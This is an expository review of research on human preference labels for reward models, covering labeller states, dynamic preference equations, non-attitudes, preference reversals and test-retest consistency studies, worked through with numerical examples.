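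Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that influences a label but isn't an input to the reward model. Their examples include the labeller's identity and the day of the week. They point out that Thurstone's noisy readings fit the same framework, with the hidden variable being an independent normal draw for each response.

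Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk accept that state effects which are independent and centred on a stable preference behave like that noise, so they will average out with more labels. They are right about which response wins, but the inferred gap will still be too small. Suppose a labeller's gap is 1 on average, and her state moves it up to 2 or down to 0 equally often. Across both states she chooses A 69% of the time, which implies a gap of 0.80. This would be harmless if every gap shrank by the same proportion, since the units of reward are arbitrary. But moods probably affect comparisons of condolence letters more than comparisons of tax advice, in which case the reward model will understate the differences between condolence letters relative to those between pieces of tax advice.

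### One reward function for several states

With only one pair of responses, the inferred reward gap can always reproduce the pooled labels exactly. With a third response, this may be impossible. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, give the exact condition. One Bradley–Terry model can represent the pooled preferences only if each response can be assigned a positive number such that, for every pair A and B, the number of labels for A over B divided by the number for B over A equals A's assigned number divided by B's. In terms of rewards, the gaps from A to B and from B to C must add up to the gap from A to C.

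Mixing states breaks this condition even when each state satisfies it. Suppose a third response, C, is even shorter and less accurate than B, and the gap between B and C is the same as the gap between A and B, which is +2 when the labeller is rested and −1 when she is tired. If half the labels come from each state, A beats B in 57.5% of labels, and B beats C equally often. Adding the two inferred gaps gives 0.60, so A should beat C in 65% of labels. But the gap between A and C is +4 when she is rested and −2 when she is tired, so A beats C in only 55%.

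No set of three rewards reproduces these figures. Pukdee and colleagues prove that in this case training produces the closest Bradley–Terry model, with closeness weighted by how often each pair appears in the data. If the three pairs appear equally often, the fitted model predicts 54% for each neighbouring pair and 58% for A against C, which is slightly wrong for all three. If developers collect labels only for neighbouring pairs, the model fits those labels perfectly, but its prediction for A against C is off by ten percentage points.

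According to Siththaranjan and colleagues, with plenty of data and equal numbers of comparisons for every pair, the learned reward ranks responses by their Borda count, a voting rule that here amounts to a response's average share of wins against all the others. This ranking can contradict the direct comparison of two responses. For example, suppose a labeller compares a long, thorough answer A, a short answer B, and a short answer C that contains a mistake. When rested, she ranks them A, B, C, and 60% of the labels come from this state. When tired, she prefers even the flawed short answer to the long one, so she ranks them B, C, A. For simplicity, she makes no random errors.

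A then wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. B wins 40% against A but 100% against C, for an average of 70%. The reward model gives B the highest reward, although A wins most comparisons between the two. Without C in the dataset, A would have come first.

If the gaps don't add up, something is missing from the reward function, but the mismatch doesn't show what. A single pair can't show even that much, because a steady labeller with a gap of 0.30 produces the same 57.5% as the mixture of rested and tired states. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a proof that comparisons between two responses can't identify hidden types of labeller, and that identifying them takes rankings of at least three responses. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) reports that users can't be sorted into groups, with a reward estimated for each group, when they are anonymous and may each supply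 just one comparison.

One objection to the second view as a whole is that r(x, y | s) can take any form, so somebody who is free to invent states can explain any pattern of disagreement. The view is testable only if its proponents tie states to something observable, such as time. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk do this, and would count it against their hypothesis if the mix of labels stayed stable over time, after allowing for changes in topics, models and guidelines, or if labellers' answers showed no drift within a session.

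### How states change

So far the states have been fixed categories. In *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models* (2022), Curmei, Haupt and colleagues wrote equations for how preferences change from one moment to the next. They studied recommendation systems, which choose the next video or song for a user. Lambert took the three psychological effects in his Interconnects essay from this paper.

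Curmei and colleagues describe each item with a list of numbers, v, which might represent how much sport or comedy it contains. A second list, u, describes what the user currently likes. The user's rating is the sum of the products of the matching numbers in u and v, plus random noise. Each item's v stays the same, while u changes after each item. All three rules contain a rate γ between 0 and 1 that controls how fast u changes. In the arithmetic below, u and v are single numbers.

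**Mere exposure** is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. The rule moves the preference a fixed fraction of the way towards whatever the person has just seen:

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + γ(vₜ − uₜ)

Suppose a labeller's liking for bulleted lists starts at 0.2, a response with bullets has the value 1, and γ is 0.1, the rate Curmei and colleagues used in their simulations. Her first exposure moves her preference a tenth of the way from 0.2 to 1, to 0.28. After n exposures her preference is 1 − 0.8 × 0.9ⁿ, which is 0.53 after five and about 0.72 after ten. If two responses differ only in that one has bullets, her chance of preferring the bulleted one rises from 55% to 67% over those ten exposures.

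But a labeller sees both responses in every comparison, and a response without bullets, which has the value 0, moves her preference back toward 0. If exactly one response in each pair has bullets, her preference settles near 0.5. If nine responses in ten have them, it settles around 0.9. Under this rule, labellers come to like whatever the model that wrote the responses tends to produce.

The classic illustration, from the late 1960s, is a student covered by a black bag who attended a class at Oregon State University. The other students were hostile at first and later became friendly. Curmei and colleagues also cite a review of some 200 studies, many of which used material that meant nothing to the participants, such as Japanese characters they couldn't read. An experiment by Hekkert, Thurgood and Whitfield is closer to ordinary judgments of taste. They repeatedly showed people pictures of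 invented but plausible products in various proportions, and each extra exposure raised the attractiveness rating by an average of 0.2 points on a seven-point scale. The increase was only 0.03 points when the presentation drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

A single fixed rate doesn't fit all of this research. *The Mere Exposure Effect in the Domain of Haptics*, a study of objects explored by touch, found that familiarity increased liking for complex objects but made no difference for simple ones. Boredom is one suggested reason.

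**Operant conditioning** is the tendency to repeat what has brought rewards and avoid what has brought punishments. Curmei and colleagues translate this into surprise. An item that is better than expected pulls the preference towards it, and one that is worse than expected pushes the preference towards its opposite:

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + γ|S|(sign(S) × vₜ − uₜ)

S is the surprise. It is the arctangent of the current rating minus a weighted average of earlier ratings, in which recent ratings count for more. (The printed formula subtracts them in the opposite order, which contradicts the explanation around it.)

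Suppose a labeller's preference for an item of value 1 is 0.5. If her recent ratings averaged 0, the item is a pleasant surprise with S = 0.46, and her preference rises by about 0.02. If they averaged 1, the item is an equally large disappointment, and her preference falls by about 0.07. So the same item can raise or lower her preference depending on her recent ratings, and disappointment has about three times the effect. Curmei and colleagues noticed this asymmetry and think the rule may need changing. In their simulations, the rule also made preferences swing up and down repeatedly, a pattern they had not found in the psychological literature.

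The evidence is also less direct here. The standard example is B. F. Skinner's hungry rat, which pressed a button more and more often because food came out. In a more relevant experiment, people chose between two simulated online shops that differed in things like price, delivery time and shipping cost, and a significant fraction followed these incentives. This shows a change in behaviour, but Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that treating it as a change in preference is a further assumption, which behaviourists like Skinner avoided.

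**Hedonic adaptation** is the tendency for changes in happiness to fade. The preference returns to a personal baseline b, whatever the person sees:

uₜ₊₁ = uₜ + γ(b − uₜ)

If the labeller who reached 0.72 has a baseline of 0.2 and stops seeing bullets, she falls back to 0.38 after ten steps at a rate of 0.1.

Curmei and colleagues introduce the effect with Philip Brickman's research on lottery winners and people with paraplegia, which they summarise as showing that major life events made a negligible difference to happiness. They also cite several short experiments on everyday pleasures, all of which measured enjoyment on a 100-point scale:

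| What people experienced | Period | Fall in enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| A sticker they had chosen for an everyday object | 3 days | 4.5 points |
| An image from a web search | Six 10-second viewings | 1.75 to 7.75 points |
| A painting | Three 15-second viewings | About 12 points |
| A song | From 10 seconds in to one minute in | 15 points |

These declines are large for such brief exposures. However, enjoyment can fall without returning to a baseline, and boredom with the particular song would also make it fall.

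The mere-exposure and adaptation experiments also found opposite effects. With repetition, people liked the product pictures more and the paintings less. If both rules act on our labeller at a rate of 0.1, and she sees only bulleted responses, her preference settles at 0.6, halfway between the item's value and her baseline. With other rates, it could settle almost anywhere between 0.2 and 1. Without measured rates, we can't use the equations to predict how far a labeller's preference will drift, or even in which direction if more than one effect acts on it.

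Curmei and colleagues say in a footnote that they don't claim their models will fit data from real recommendation systems, and they left that comparison to later work. They chose simple equations to demonstrate a method for building and criticising models of changing preferences. Lambert's use of the three effects for labellers is a reasonable analogy, but it adds no measurements. The equations also assume that a person already has a preference about content she has never seen, and this basic premise may not hold for labellers.

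### Why successive labels stop being independent

Lambert and colleagues objected that training treats labels given in sequence as independent. The example of the rested and tired labeller shows how badly that assumption can fail.

Suppose we don't know which state the labeller is in, and both are equally likely. The chance that she prefers A, the longer answer, is 57.5%. If she chooses A, the probability that she is rested rises from 50% to 77%. If her state hasn't changed by a second, similar comparison, the chance that she chooses the longer answer again is 74%. If she had chosen B the first time, the chance that she chooses the longer answer in the second comparison would be 35%. Her first label therefore changes our prediction of her second, even if the second comparison has a different prompt and two new responses.

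Here the labels are related only because they share a cause, the labeller's state. If we knew her state, they would be independent again. Curmei and colleagues' rules for mere exposure and operant conditioning create a stronger dependence, because what she reads changes her state, so the order of the responses matters. Under the mere-exposure rule, a labeller who starts at 0.2 and reads ten responses with bullets followed by ten without finishes with a preference of 0.25. If she reads the same twenty responses in the opposite order, she finishes at 0.68. Shuffling the dataset before training can't undo this, because the order has already affected her labels.

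Experiments have found that the item a person has just judged can affect their next judgment. Chang, Kim and Cho (2017), in *Sequential effects in preference decision*, asked sixteen students to rate art photographs from −3 to 3. Each photograph that an earlier group had found neutral appeared twice, right after a photograph that group liked and right after one it disliked. The students rated the neutral photographs about 0.14 standard deviations higher when they followed a liked one, and none of the students had noticed the arrangement. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, found that preceding items also affected labels in three crowdsourced datasets. They note that a poor item may lower the next item's score or raise it through contrast.

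Neither study is conclusive about preference labels. Chang and colleagues' students rated one photograph at a time, so a good feeling left over from the previous photograph could raise the next rating. In a comparison, that feeling would raise the labeller's opinion of both responses equally and wouldn't affect which one they prefer. Carry-over changes a preference label only when it favours one of the two responses, for instance when a labeller has just read a long, tedious answer and one response in the next pair is also long and tedious.

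## Third view: some labels record no settled preference

On the third view, a labeller sometimes has no preference between two responses until she is asked to pick one. Her label then can't be accurate or inaccurate, because there is no true value to compare it with. The first two views both assume that she already has a preference, which her label may or may not match.

This idea is much older than language models. Political scientists noticed that people answer survey questions even when they seem to have no opinion, and psychologists found that people can give opposite answers to two equivalent questions, as if they worked out their preference each time they were asked.

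### Answers from people with no opinion

A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no opinion on the question. The classic evidence comes from Philip Converse's *The Nature of Belief Systems in Mass Publics* (1964). Interviewers asked the same Americans the same policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by tossing a coin.

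Converse found that people's answers from the first interview predicted their answers in the third as well as those from the second did. If people had been changing their minds, their answers should have drifted further apart over four years than over two. The overall split of opinion also barely moved, so changes in one direction would have had to almost exactly cancel changes in the other.

Converse proposed instead that some people hold a fixed opinion and everyone else answers at random. Random answers match half the time, so if a fraction s of people hold opinions, the share who take the same side twice is s + (1 − s)/2. If that share is 13 in 20, s is 0.3, which would mean that 70% of the respondents were guessing. This "black and white" model fitted one question almost perfectly, about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electrical power. Converse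 estimated that fewer than 20% of the electorate had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, and he attributed the difference to a small third group who had truly changed their minds.

Critics such as Christopher Achen instead thought people had stable attitudes that vague questions measured badly, according to Smith's review of the dispute in *Nonattitudes* (1981). This is the first view of preference labels, applied to surveys, and the 13 in 20 figure is consistent with it. Suppose each person leans one way and gives the answer they lean towards 77.4% of the time. Two answers from the same person then match with probability 0.774² + 0.226², which is also about 0.65.

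A third interview doesn't help distinguish the two models if we only count which side people took, because both predict that 47.5% will take the same side all three times. With a fourth interview, Converse's model predicts that 39% will take the same side every time, and the critics' model predicts 36%. Repeated answers are therefore a weak way to tell a group with many guessers from one in which everyone has a mild preference.

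Converse had better evidence from people whose unprompted comments showed that they cared about an issue. Their answers to the same question were much steadier, almost as stable as party loyalties. If bad wording were the whole problem, it should have made their answers unstable too. Smith accepts that many survey answers are non-attitudes but rejects the sharp division between attitudes and non-attitudes, because he thinks opinions run along a continuum from no opinion to firm conviction.

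He also collected evidence that people rarely volunteer their ignorance. In one study, between 14% and 47% of those who couldn't define a term in a question still gave an opinion on it. In the 1978 General Social Survey, 4.7% of Americans said "don't know" when asked to place themselves on a scale from conservative to liberal. When interviewers offered "don't know" as an answer, 22.4% chose it. A labelling interface that requires a choice between A and B doesn't let people say they have no preference.

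None of these percentages estimates anything about preference labels. A labeller can see both responses, while a person answering a question about housing policy has to answer entirely from memory. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this difference and accept that many labels probably rest on stable preferences, especially when one response is clearly better. They expect non-attitudes mostly where the criteria are abstract or unfamiliar.

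### Preferences that depend on how one asks

Someone who does care about the outcome may still not have a settled preference. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, asked 173 students to choose between bets like these:

- a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1
- a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2

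The average payoffs are almost identical, at $3.95 and $3.94. About an hour after choosing, the students saw each bet on its own and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. If a person has one underlying value for each bet, she should also set the higher price on the bet she chose.

The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but they usually put a higher price on the riskier one. Of the 173 students, 127 priced the riskier bet higher in every pair where they had chosen the safer one. Lichtenstein and Slovic had predicted this reversal. They thought that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and don't reduce it enough for the risk. People choosing between bets have no such starting point, so they give more weight to the chance of winning.

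They also checked whether careless answers could explain the result. Suppose each student truly prefers the safer bet with probability p, and sometimes gives the wrong answer by accident, at one rate when choosing and another when pricing. To fit the observed answers, p(1 − p) would have to be 0.295, but its maximum is 0.25, when p is one half. With p at one half, the two kinds of reversal should be equally common whatever the error rates, but students chose the safer bet and priced the riskier one higher in 42.5% of cases, and did the opposite in only 3.1%.

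In a third experiment, 14 students played for real money after long individual instructions, and 11 of them still reversed at least once. Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed 11 students and tried to talk them out of their inconsistencies. Two refused to change anything, even after hearing how a trader could exploit them. One interviewed student had answered questions about the same two bets three times. He chose the safer bet and priced it at 400 points every time, but priced the riskier bet at 500, 650 and 550. His choices and his prices were each consistent, but they implied opposite preferences.

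Slovic's *The Construction of Preference* (1995) reviews the twenty-odd years of research that followed. This research concerns procedure invariance, the principle that equivalent ways of asking must produce the same order. Weighing has this property, since the heavier of two stones sinks on a balance and also gives the larger reading on a scale.

The preferences people express often depend on how they are asked, even when no gambling is involved. In one study, 67% of people chose a road safety programme that saved more lives over one that cost less per life saved. Other groups saw the same two programmes with one figure missing, and filled in the figure that would make the programmes equally attractive. Someone who wrote that the first programme would have to cost $40 million to be as good as the second, when it really cost $55 million, must prefer the second. By this reasoning, only 4%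 preferred the programme that saved more lives. In another study, 41% of people chose cleaner air over a better computer but put a higher price on the computer.

Slovic concludes that people often construct a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations the question brings to mind, mainly when the decision is important, complex or unfamiliar. In experiments on preference reversals, people choose one bet but put a higher price on the other. Later experiments traced most of these reversals to prices that were too high compared with people's choices, but Slovic points out that this doesn't make the choice the true preference and the price a distortion of it. To call either answer an error, one must first decide which procedure to treat as the standard.

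One could keep the equations of the second view by treating the form of the question as part of the labeller's state. They would then give one reward when she chooses between options and another when she names a price. A developer can wait for a tired labeller to recover, but no way of asking is neutral, so here he has no normal state to wait for.

Two details limit what these experiments imply for preference labels. First, people in the bets experiment chose A but put a higher price on B; they did not rate B higher on a numerical scale, as Ghafouri and colleagues summarise it. Lichtenstein and Slovic had earlier found that ratings of attractiveness, like choices, mostly followed the odds, so the reversals are poor evidence that labellers' scores would contradict their comparisons. Second, economists eventually made the reversals disappear in experimental markets with repetition, feedback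 and harsh penalties for inconsistency. Labellers get plenty of repetition, but they rarely judge the same output twice, so they seldom have a chance to notice a contradiction.

In a labelling experiment reported in *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people compared pairs of chatbot responses and explained each choice on a separate page. Four times per person, that page showed the response they had rejected as the one they had chosen. Participants did not object in 91% of these 200 cases. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. When the other answer was shown as her choice, she praised it as specific and accurate, although it wrongly says that Lucifer is a planet.

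This suggests that many labellers are not strongly committed to their choices and can give reasons for the opposite choice when asked. It doesn't show that the original choices were arbitrary, since people made them before the swap. Some participants may have forgotten the text, or noticed the swap and said nothing, and 40% showed some sign of awareness. Asking participants to judge the same pairs again would have tested more directly whether they had a preference.

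### A classification of labels

Ghafouri and colleagues bring these ideas together in a classification of labels, with a test for each category.

| Category | Where the label comes from | Test | What to do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The labeller has no preference but the task requires an answer | Repeat the item later and see whether the answer changes | Exclude it or give it less weight |
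| Constructed preference | The labeller forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out | Change the wording but not the meaning | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artifact | The labeller misreads the task, pays no attention or misuses the scale | Swap the order of the two responses | Fix the task or screen the labellers |
| Genuine preference | The labeller has a real attitude, though it may not be fully formed | Check that the answer survives the other tests and fits her answers to related items | Use it for training |

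The score for the first three tests is the proportion of items she answers the same way both times. On a 100-point scale, two ratings within 15 points of each other can count as the same. With two options, a score near 0.5 on repeated items suggests she is guessing.

Several tests are useful because each one can miss a problem. A labeller with no opinion who always clicks the left-hand response will score a perfect 1 on repeated items. If the developers swap the positions of the responses, she will switch from A to B every time, and her score will fall to 0.

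Ghafouri and colleagues admit that the boundary between non-attitudes and constructed preferences is blurred, since an extreme non-attitude and a very unstable constructed preference can produce identical answers. They separate the two by content, calling an inconsistent answer a non-attitude if they can think of no reason to prefer one rating over another, and a constructed preference if they can think of several reasons that favor different ratings.

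### How common each kind is

They applied the scheme to PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot responses. In 683 pairs, the same person rated responses to nearly identical prompts, and in 136 of them (20%) the two ratings differed by at least 15 points. Only 65 of those 136 pairs had the same response as well as the same prompt. In the other 71, people may have given different scores because one response was better. The rate also depends heavily on which pairs are counted. In an appendix, they applied the same similarity threshold to a pool of 43,933 pairs and found that 55% were inconsistent.

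A stricter comparison left 44 pairs in which the prompt, response and model were identical. Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of these as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, someone wrote "Hello", the chatbot offered to help, and the same person scored this exchange 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The constructed preferences include scores of 87 and 54 for a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A person could see that answer as balanced or as evasive. The artifacts include scores of 47 and 1 from the same person for a reply that only repeated the user's question.

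These figures don't mean that 57% of labels are non-attitudes. The researchers selected the 44 pairs because the scores conflicted, and left out identical items that received similar scores. Three conflicting scores for one greeting also count as three pairs, so one person can have a large effect on such a small sample. The researchers classified each case by their own reading, and the person who scored the greeting may have been responding to something real that the text doesn't show, such as how long the reply took to appear.

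The results also offer little support for the researchers' claim that these problems are common in the value judgments that matter most for alignment. All 25 non-attitudes concerned generic exchanges or factual questions. Only four of the 44 pairs involved value-laden content, and the researchers classified three of those as constructed preferences and the fourth as genuine. Their method partly produced this pattern, because they used the type of content to help decide the category.

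The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains 100 people's ratings of how harmful various prompts are. Ghafouri and colleagues found three pairs of prompts in it that they considered equivalent, and compared each person's ratings of the two prompts in a pair. In 71% of the 281 comparisons, the two ratings were within 15 points of each other, but in 16.7% they differed by more than 30. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

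Those two prompts may not be as equivalent as they look, though. The average rating fell by 15 points between them, which suggests that many people saw a real difference in the wording. Two questions about finding security flaws in an app are better evidence. Their average ratings were 48 and 49, yet 22% of people rated them more than 30 points apart. For a third pair, about the education of Goldman Sachs executives, only 5% did. Sensitivity to wording seems to vary widely by topic, but three pairs are too few to estimate how much.

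Both datasets contain ratings, but most reward models learn from comparisons, where a mood that raises or lowers both scores equally cancels out. The study shows that people's scores can be very unstable, but we can't infer from it how many pairwise labels are non-attitudes.

### Is a 75% preference still a preference?

Defenders of the first view can accept all this variation. If a labeller chooses A over B in 75% of contexts, a random utility model treats this as a weak preference for A, with a reward gap of ln 3, or about 1.1. These defenders can argue that it doesn't matter whether she already had this preference or formed it when asked.

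Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right way to treat a constructed preference, if the variation comes from weighing legitimate considerations differently. They object that the same model can't distinguish it from two other cases. Consider three ways in which A could win 75 labels out of 100:

1. Every labeller chooses A three times in four.
2. Half the labellers always choose A, and the rest have no opinion and guess.
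3. Every labeller chooses A whenever it appears on the left, which is half the time, and guesses otherwise.

The inferred gap is 1.1 in all three cases. In the first, this is a fair summary. In the second, it describes none of the labellers, because those with an opinion prefer A more strongly and the others don't prefer it at all. In the third, it depends on the screen layout and would be zero if A always appeared on the right.

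A richer statistical model might handle this, for example by estimating how often each labeller guesses and adding a term for position. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that such models exist, but argue that the categories call for different remedies and shouldn't be treated as points on one scale of noise. They add that inconsistency in PluriHarms was associated with lower harm ratings, which symmetric noise wouldn't explain.

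The two sides are closer than this suggests, because a model that identifies a labeller as a guesser will give her labels almost no weight, which is what Ghafouri and colleagues recommend for non-attitudes. But no model can identify her from the total of 75 labels in 100. Identifying her requires repeated items, reworded items or a record of where each response appeared. Even with repeats, the evidence accumulates slowly. A labeller who chooses A 75% of the time will agree with herself on about 62.5% of repeated pairs, against 50% for a guesser. Over 20 repeated pairs, she would average 12 or 13 matches and the guesser 10, a difference that chance could easily produce.

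### Why agreement and repeatability are not enough

A labeller who passes these tests may still be judging the wrong quality, like the one who took "helpful" to mean "informative". For *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) reviewed 132 publications on the quality of labelled data and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They argue that labelling should follow the same steps as any other measurement. A team should define the concept, design a way to measure it, apply that to the data, and then check both reliability and validity.

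Teams mostly check whether labellers agree with each other. Harvey and colleagues point out that labellers can agree because they misunderstand the concept in the same way or share a flawed assumption. Several of the people they interviewed knew this but felt they needed high agreement for others to accept their data. For preference tasks, agreement may not be meaningful, since two people can prefer different responses without either being wrong.

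Researchers much less often check whether a labeller agrees with herself. Harvey and colleagues cite a survey of more than 80,000 papers on language technology, of which 56 reported such a check. When they raised the idea with an interviewee, he replied, "I don't know that that's ever been done."

Such checks would catch many non-attitudes, but they can miss labels that come from a simple habit. Suppose a labeller compares two answers to a tax question and can't tell which is correct, so she picks the longer one. She will make the same choice next week, under slightly different instructions, and with the responses swapped. A colleague with the same habit will agree with her every time. Their labels are reliable, but they measure length, and neither labeller had a view about which answer was correct.

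Harvey and colleagues also warn against treating every disagreement as a labeller's mistake. They distinguish five sources of trouble:

- **Error:** the labeller didn't follow the instructions.
- **Ambiguity:** the instructions don't settle the answer.
- **Impossibility:** the item doesn't contain enough information.
- **Subjectivity:** the answer depends on personal values or beliefs.
- **Identity:** the wrong kind of labeller did the work, such as an AI system in a task meant to collect human preferences.

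Retraining labellers may fix the first case, but it can't supply the information missing in the third. Harvey and colleagues suggest letting people mark an item as impossible to label, to separate ambiguous items from impossible ones. Like the "don't know" option in surveys, this would give the labeller with the tax question an honest alternative to counting words.

Validity has to be checked against something other than more labels of the same kind. Some of the interviewees considered labels valid if a model trained on them made accurate predictions, but this depends on what the model predicts. If the two labellers with the tax question supply both the training data and the test data, a reward model can predict their choices perfectly by learning to prefer longer answers. A better test would use pairs in which an expert knows that the shorter answer is correct.

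## How often the same person gives the same label twice

Suppose 100 labellers each judge the same pair of responses once, and 70 of them choose A. Perhaps 70 would always choose A and 30 would always choose B, or perhaps each of the 100 would choose A about 70% of the time. We can't distinguish these cases by comparing labellers with each other, because two labellers picked at random would agree about 58% of the time in both. If everyone judged the pair again, all 100 would repeat their choice in the first case, but only about 58 would in the second.

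Disagreement between people and inconsistency within one person are separate quantities, and only repeated labels from the same person measure the second. More than a century ago, Frederic Wells measured both in *On the Variability of Individual Judgment*. Five people ranked 50 scenic postcards by preference five times, a week apart, and another five people ranked them once. Across the ten people, a card's position differed from its average by 10.5 places, and one card came first for one person and last for another. When the same person ranked the cards repeatedly, a card's position differed from that person's own average for it by 4.7 places.

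Wells suggested using this ratio to decide how subjective a judgment is. If one person's repeated judgments differ about as much as different people's judgments do, as he expected with weight, everyone is making errors around a common standard. If one person's repeated judgments differ much less than that, each person has their own standard.

Low agreement between labellers doesn't have to mean that each one is erratic. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), eight people rated pairs of chatbot responses for similarity on a five-point scale. They agreed with each other much better about the responses' form, such as layout and wording, than about their meaning. But when each person saw three pairs again in the same session, with the responses in the opposite order, they repeated their exact rating for meaning in 19 of 24 cases and for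 form in 18. These were judgments of similarity, not preference, and 24 repeats are very few.

### Seventy-five preferences, given twice

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) provides the most direct recent evidence on preferences between chatbot responses. It studied whether people like a chatbot to use stored information about them. Participants supplied details of their lives and queries from their own ChatGPT history. For each query, a language model wrote one response with access to some of those details and one without. Participants then rated one response as much better or slightly better than the other, or the two as about the same.

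Three days later, ten of the 87 participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, without seeing their earlier answers. They had expressed a preference on all 75 the first time, and they preferred the same response again in 51 (68.0%). They made the same choice in 34 of the 46 cases where their first preference had been strong (73.9%) and in 17 of the 29 where it had been slight (58.6%).

Guessing would repeat a choice less than 50% of the time here, because participants could also declare a tie, and a tie on the repeat counted as a change. In the main dataset, 18% of answers were ties. Someone who answered at random but declared ties at that rate would pick the same side again only 41% of the time, so participants repeated even their slight preferences at a rate well above chance.

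The sample is small, however. If the 75 repeats were independent, the 95% interval around 68% would run from about 57% to 77%. The repeats came from only ten people, so the actual interval should be wider. If strong and slight preferences were equally repeatable, a difference as large as the one observed would occur by chance about one time in six. Strong preferences were more repeatable, as the Bradley–Terry model predicts, since a larger reward gap should produce steadier choices. The researchers were confident enough in this pattern to discard weak preferences before fitting their reward model.

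### From agreement to a limit on prediction

Suppose a labeller has a usual choice for each pair, and each of her labels independently matches it with probability p. She gives the same label twice if both labels match her usual choice or neither does:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

An agreement of 0.68 gives p = 0.8, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.64 + 0.04. One label in five would then differ from her usual choice. Someone who knew her usual choices could predict a label correctly 80% of the time. Someone who had only her earlier label could do so 68% of the time, because either label may differ from her usual choice.

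This assumes that p is the same for every pair. Converse's "black and white" model of survey answers, applied to pairs of responses, is the opposite extreme. The labeller always makes the same choice on 36% of the pairs and tosses a coin on the other 64%. Half of the coin tosses match by luck, so agreement is again 36% + 32% = 68%. But nobody can predict a coin toss more than half the time, so the best possible accuracy is now also 68%.

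Every other mixture falls between these two. For a single pair, agreement and best accuracy are both 50% when p is 0.5 and both 100% when p is 1. In between, accuracy is always higher than agreement, so average accuracy can't be lower than the average agreement of 68%. Agreement rises faster and faster as p goes up, so for a given average agreement, average accuracy is highest when p is the same for every pair, which here gives an upper limit of 80%.

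| First preference | Same side on the repeat | p, if equal for all pairs | Range for the best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | 58.6% | 0.71 | 59–71% |
| Strong | 73.9% | 0.85 | 74–85% |
| All | 68.0% | 0.80 | 68–80% |

The researchers' reward model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, which they describe as approaching the 73.9% repeat rate. But the repeat rate is only the lowest estimate of the best accuracy a predictor could reach. The model could have anywhere from one to twelve percentage points left to gain, even before allowing for the uncertainty in a figure based on 46 repeats. This limit also assumes a predictor that has information about each person's usual choices, whereas the researchers tested their model on people who were not in its training data, which is harder.

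The formula allows only two answers, but the 24 changed answers include any ties, which the published results don't separate from reversals. If 14 of the 75 repeats were ties, close to the rate in the main dataset, then participants chose the same side in 51 of the other 61 cases, or 84%. Using only those 61 would raise p to 0.91. A labeller who moves from "slightly better" to "about the same" has changed her mind much less than one who switches from A to B, so an estimate of p that treats both changes alike is probably too low.

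The calculation also assumes that the labeller's usual choice stayed the same for three days, and that her departures from it on the two occasions were unrelated. On the second view of labels, some departures come from her state at the time. A predictor given the information that she was tired could anticipate those departures and exceed 80% accuracy. The 80% limit applies to predictors that are given only the labeller's identity, the prompt and the responses, which is more than an ordinary reward model is given.

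### Repeated choices in larger samples

Survey researchers have collected many more repeated choices. In a conjoint experiment, people choose between two options that differ in several features, such as two job applicants or two flats. Clayton, Horiuchi and colleagues (2026), in *Correcting Measurement Error Bias in Conjoint Survey Experiments*, ran 13 surveys with 9,472 respondents to measure how repeatable these choices are.

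For their main test, Clayton and colleagues re-ran eight published studies on subjects such as housing developments, climate agreements and political candidates. Each respondent made five choices and then a sixth, which repeated the first with the left and right options swapped. Although only moments had passed, people chose the same option just 77% of the time on average, with individual studies ranging from 73.0% to 80.7%. The formula they use to turn agreement into error gives p = 0.87, where p is the probability that a respondent makes their usual choice, so about 13% of choices would depart from it.

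Inattention explains only part of this inconsistency. Clayton and colleagues had already excluded respondents who failed an attention check. In another of their surveys, which repeated the choices a week later, attentive respondents chose the same option 81% of the time and inattentive ones 69%.

The kind of question made a larger difference. When one survey asked people directly about their party preference and two policy issues, between 87% and 97% gave the same answer about a week later. When the same respondents chose between candidates described by several such features, and so had to weigh the features against each other, they repeated only 79.5% of their choices. Choosing between two chatbot responses also means weighing several qualities, such as accuracy against length, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to preference labels.

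The timing of the repeats helps separate the first view from the second. If slow changes in people's moods or tastes caused most of the inconsistency, choices should be much steadier over minutes than over weeks. In most of the surveys that Clayton and colleagues repeated after a week or more, agreement was between 69% and 79%, which overlaps heavily with the range for repeats moments apart. In one survey about housing, which had both kinds of repeat, agreement fell from 88% within a session to 79% two weeks later, so more than half of the inconsistency was present within one session. The comparison is rough, since fewer people took part in the second session, but it suggests that momentary variation is at least as important as slow drift. The memory study had only one interval, so its 68% can't be divided this way.

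Clayton and colleagues treat each departure from a fixed preference as an error. They acknowledge in an appendix that the data would look very similar if people chose each option in proportion to how strongly they favoured it, so that someone 60% in favour of A would choose it 60% of the time. The repeat rate alone can't distinguish between these two explanations.

### Labelling tasks without preferences

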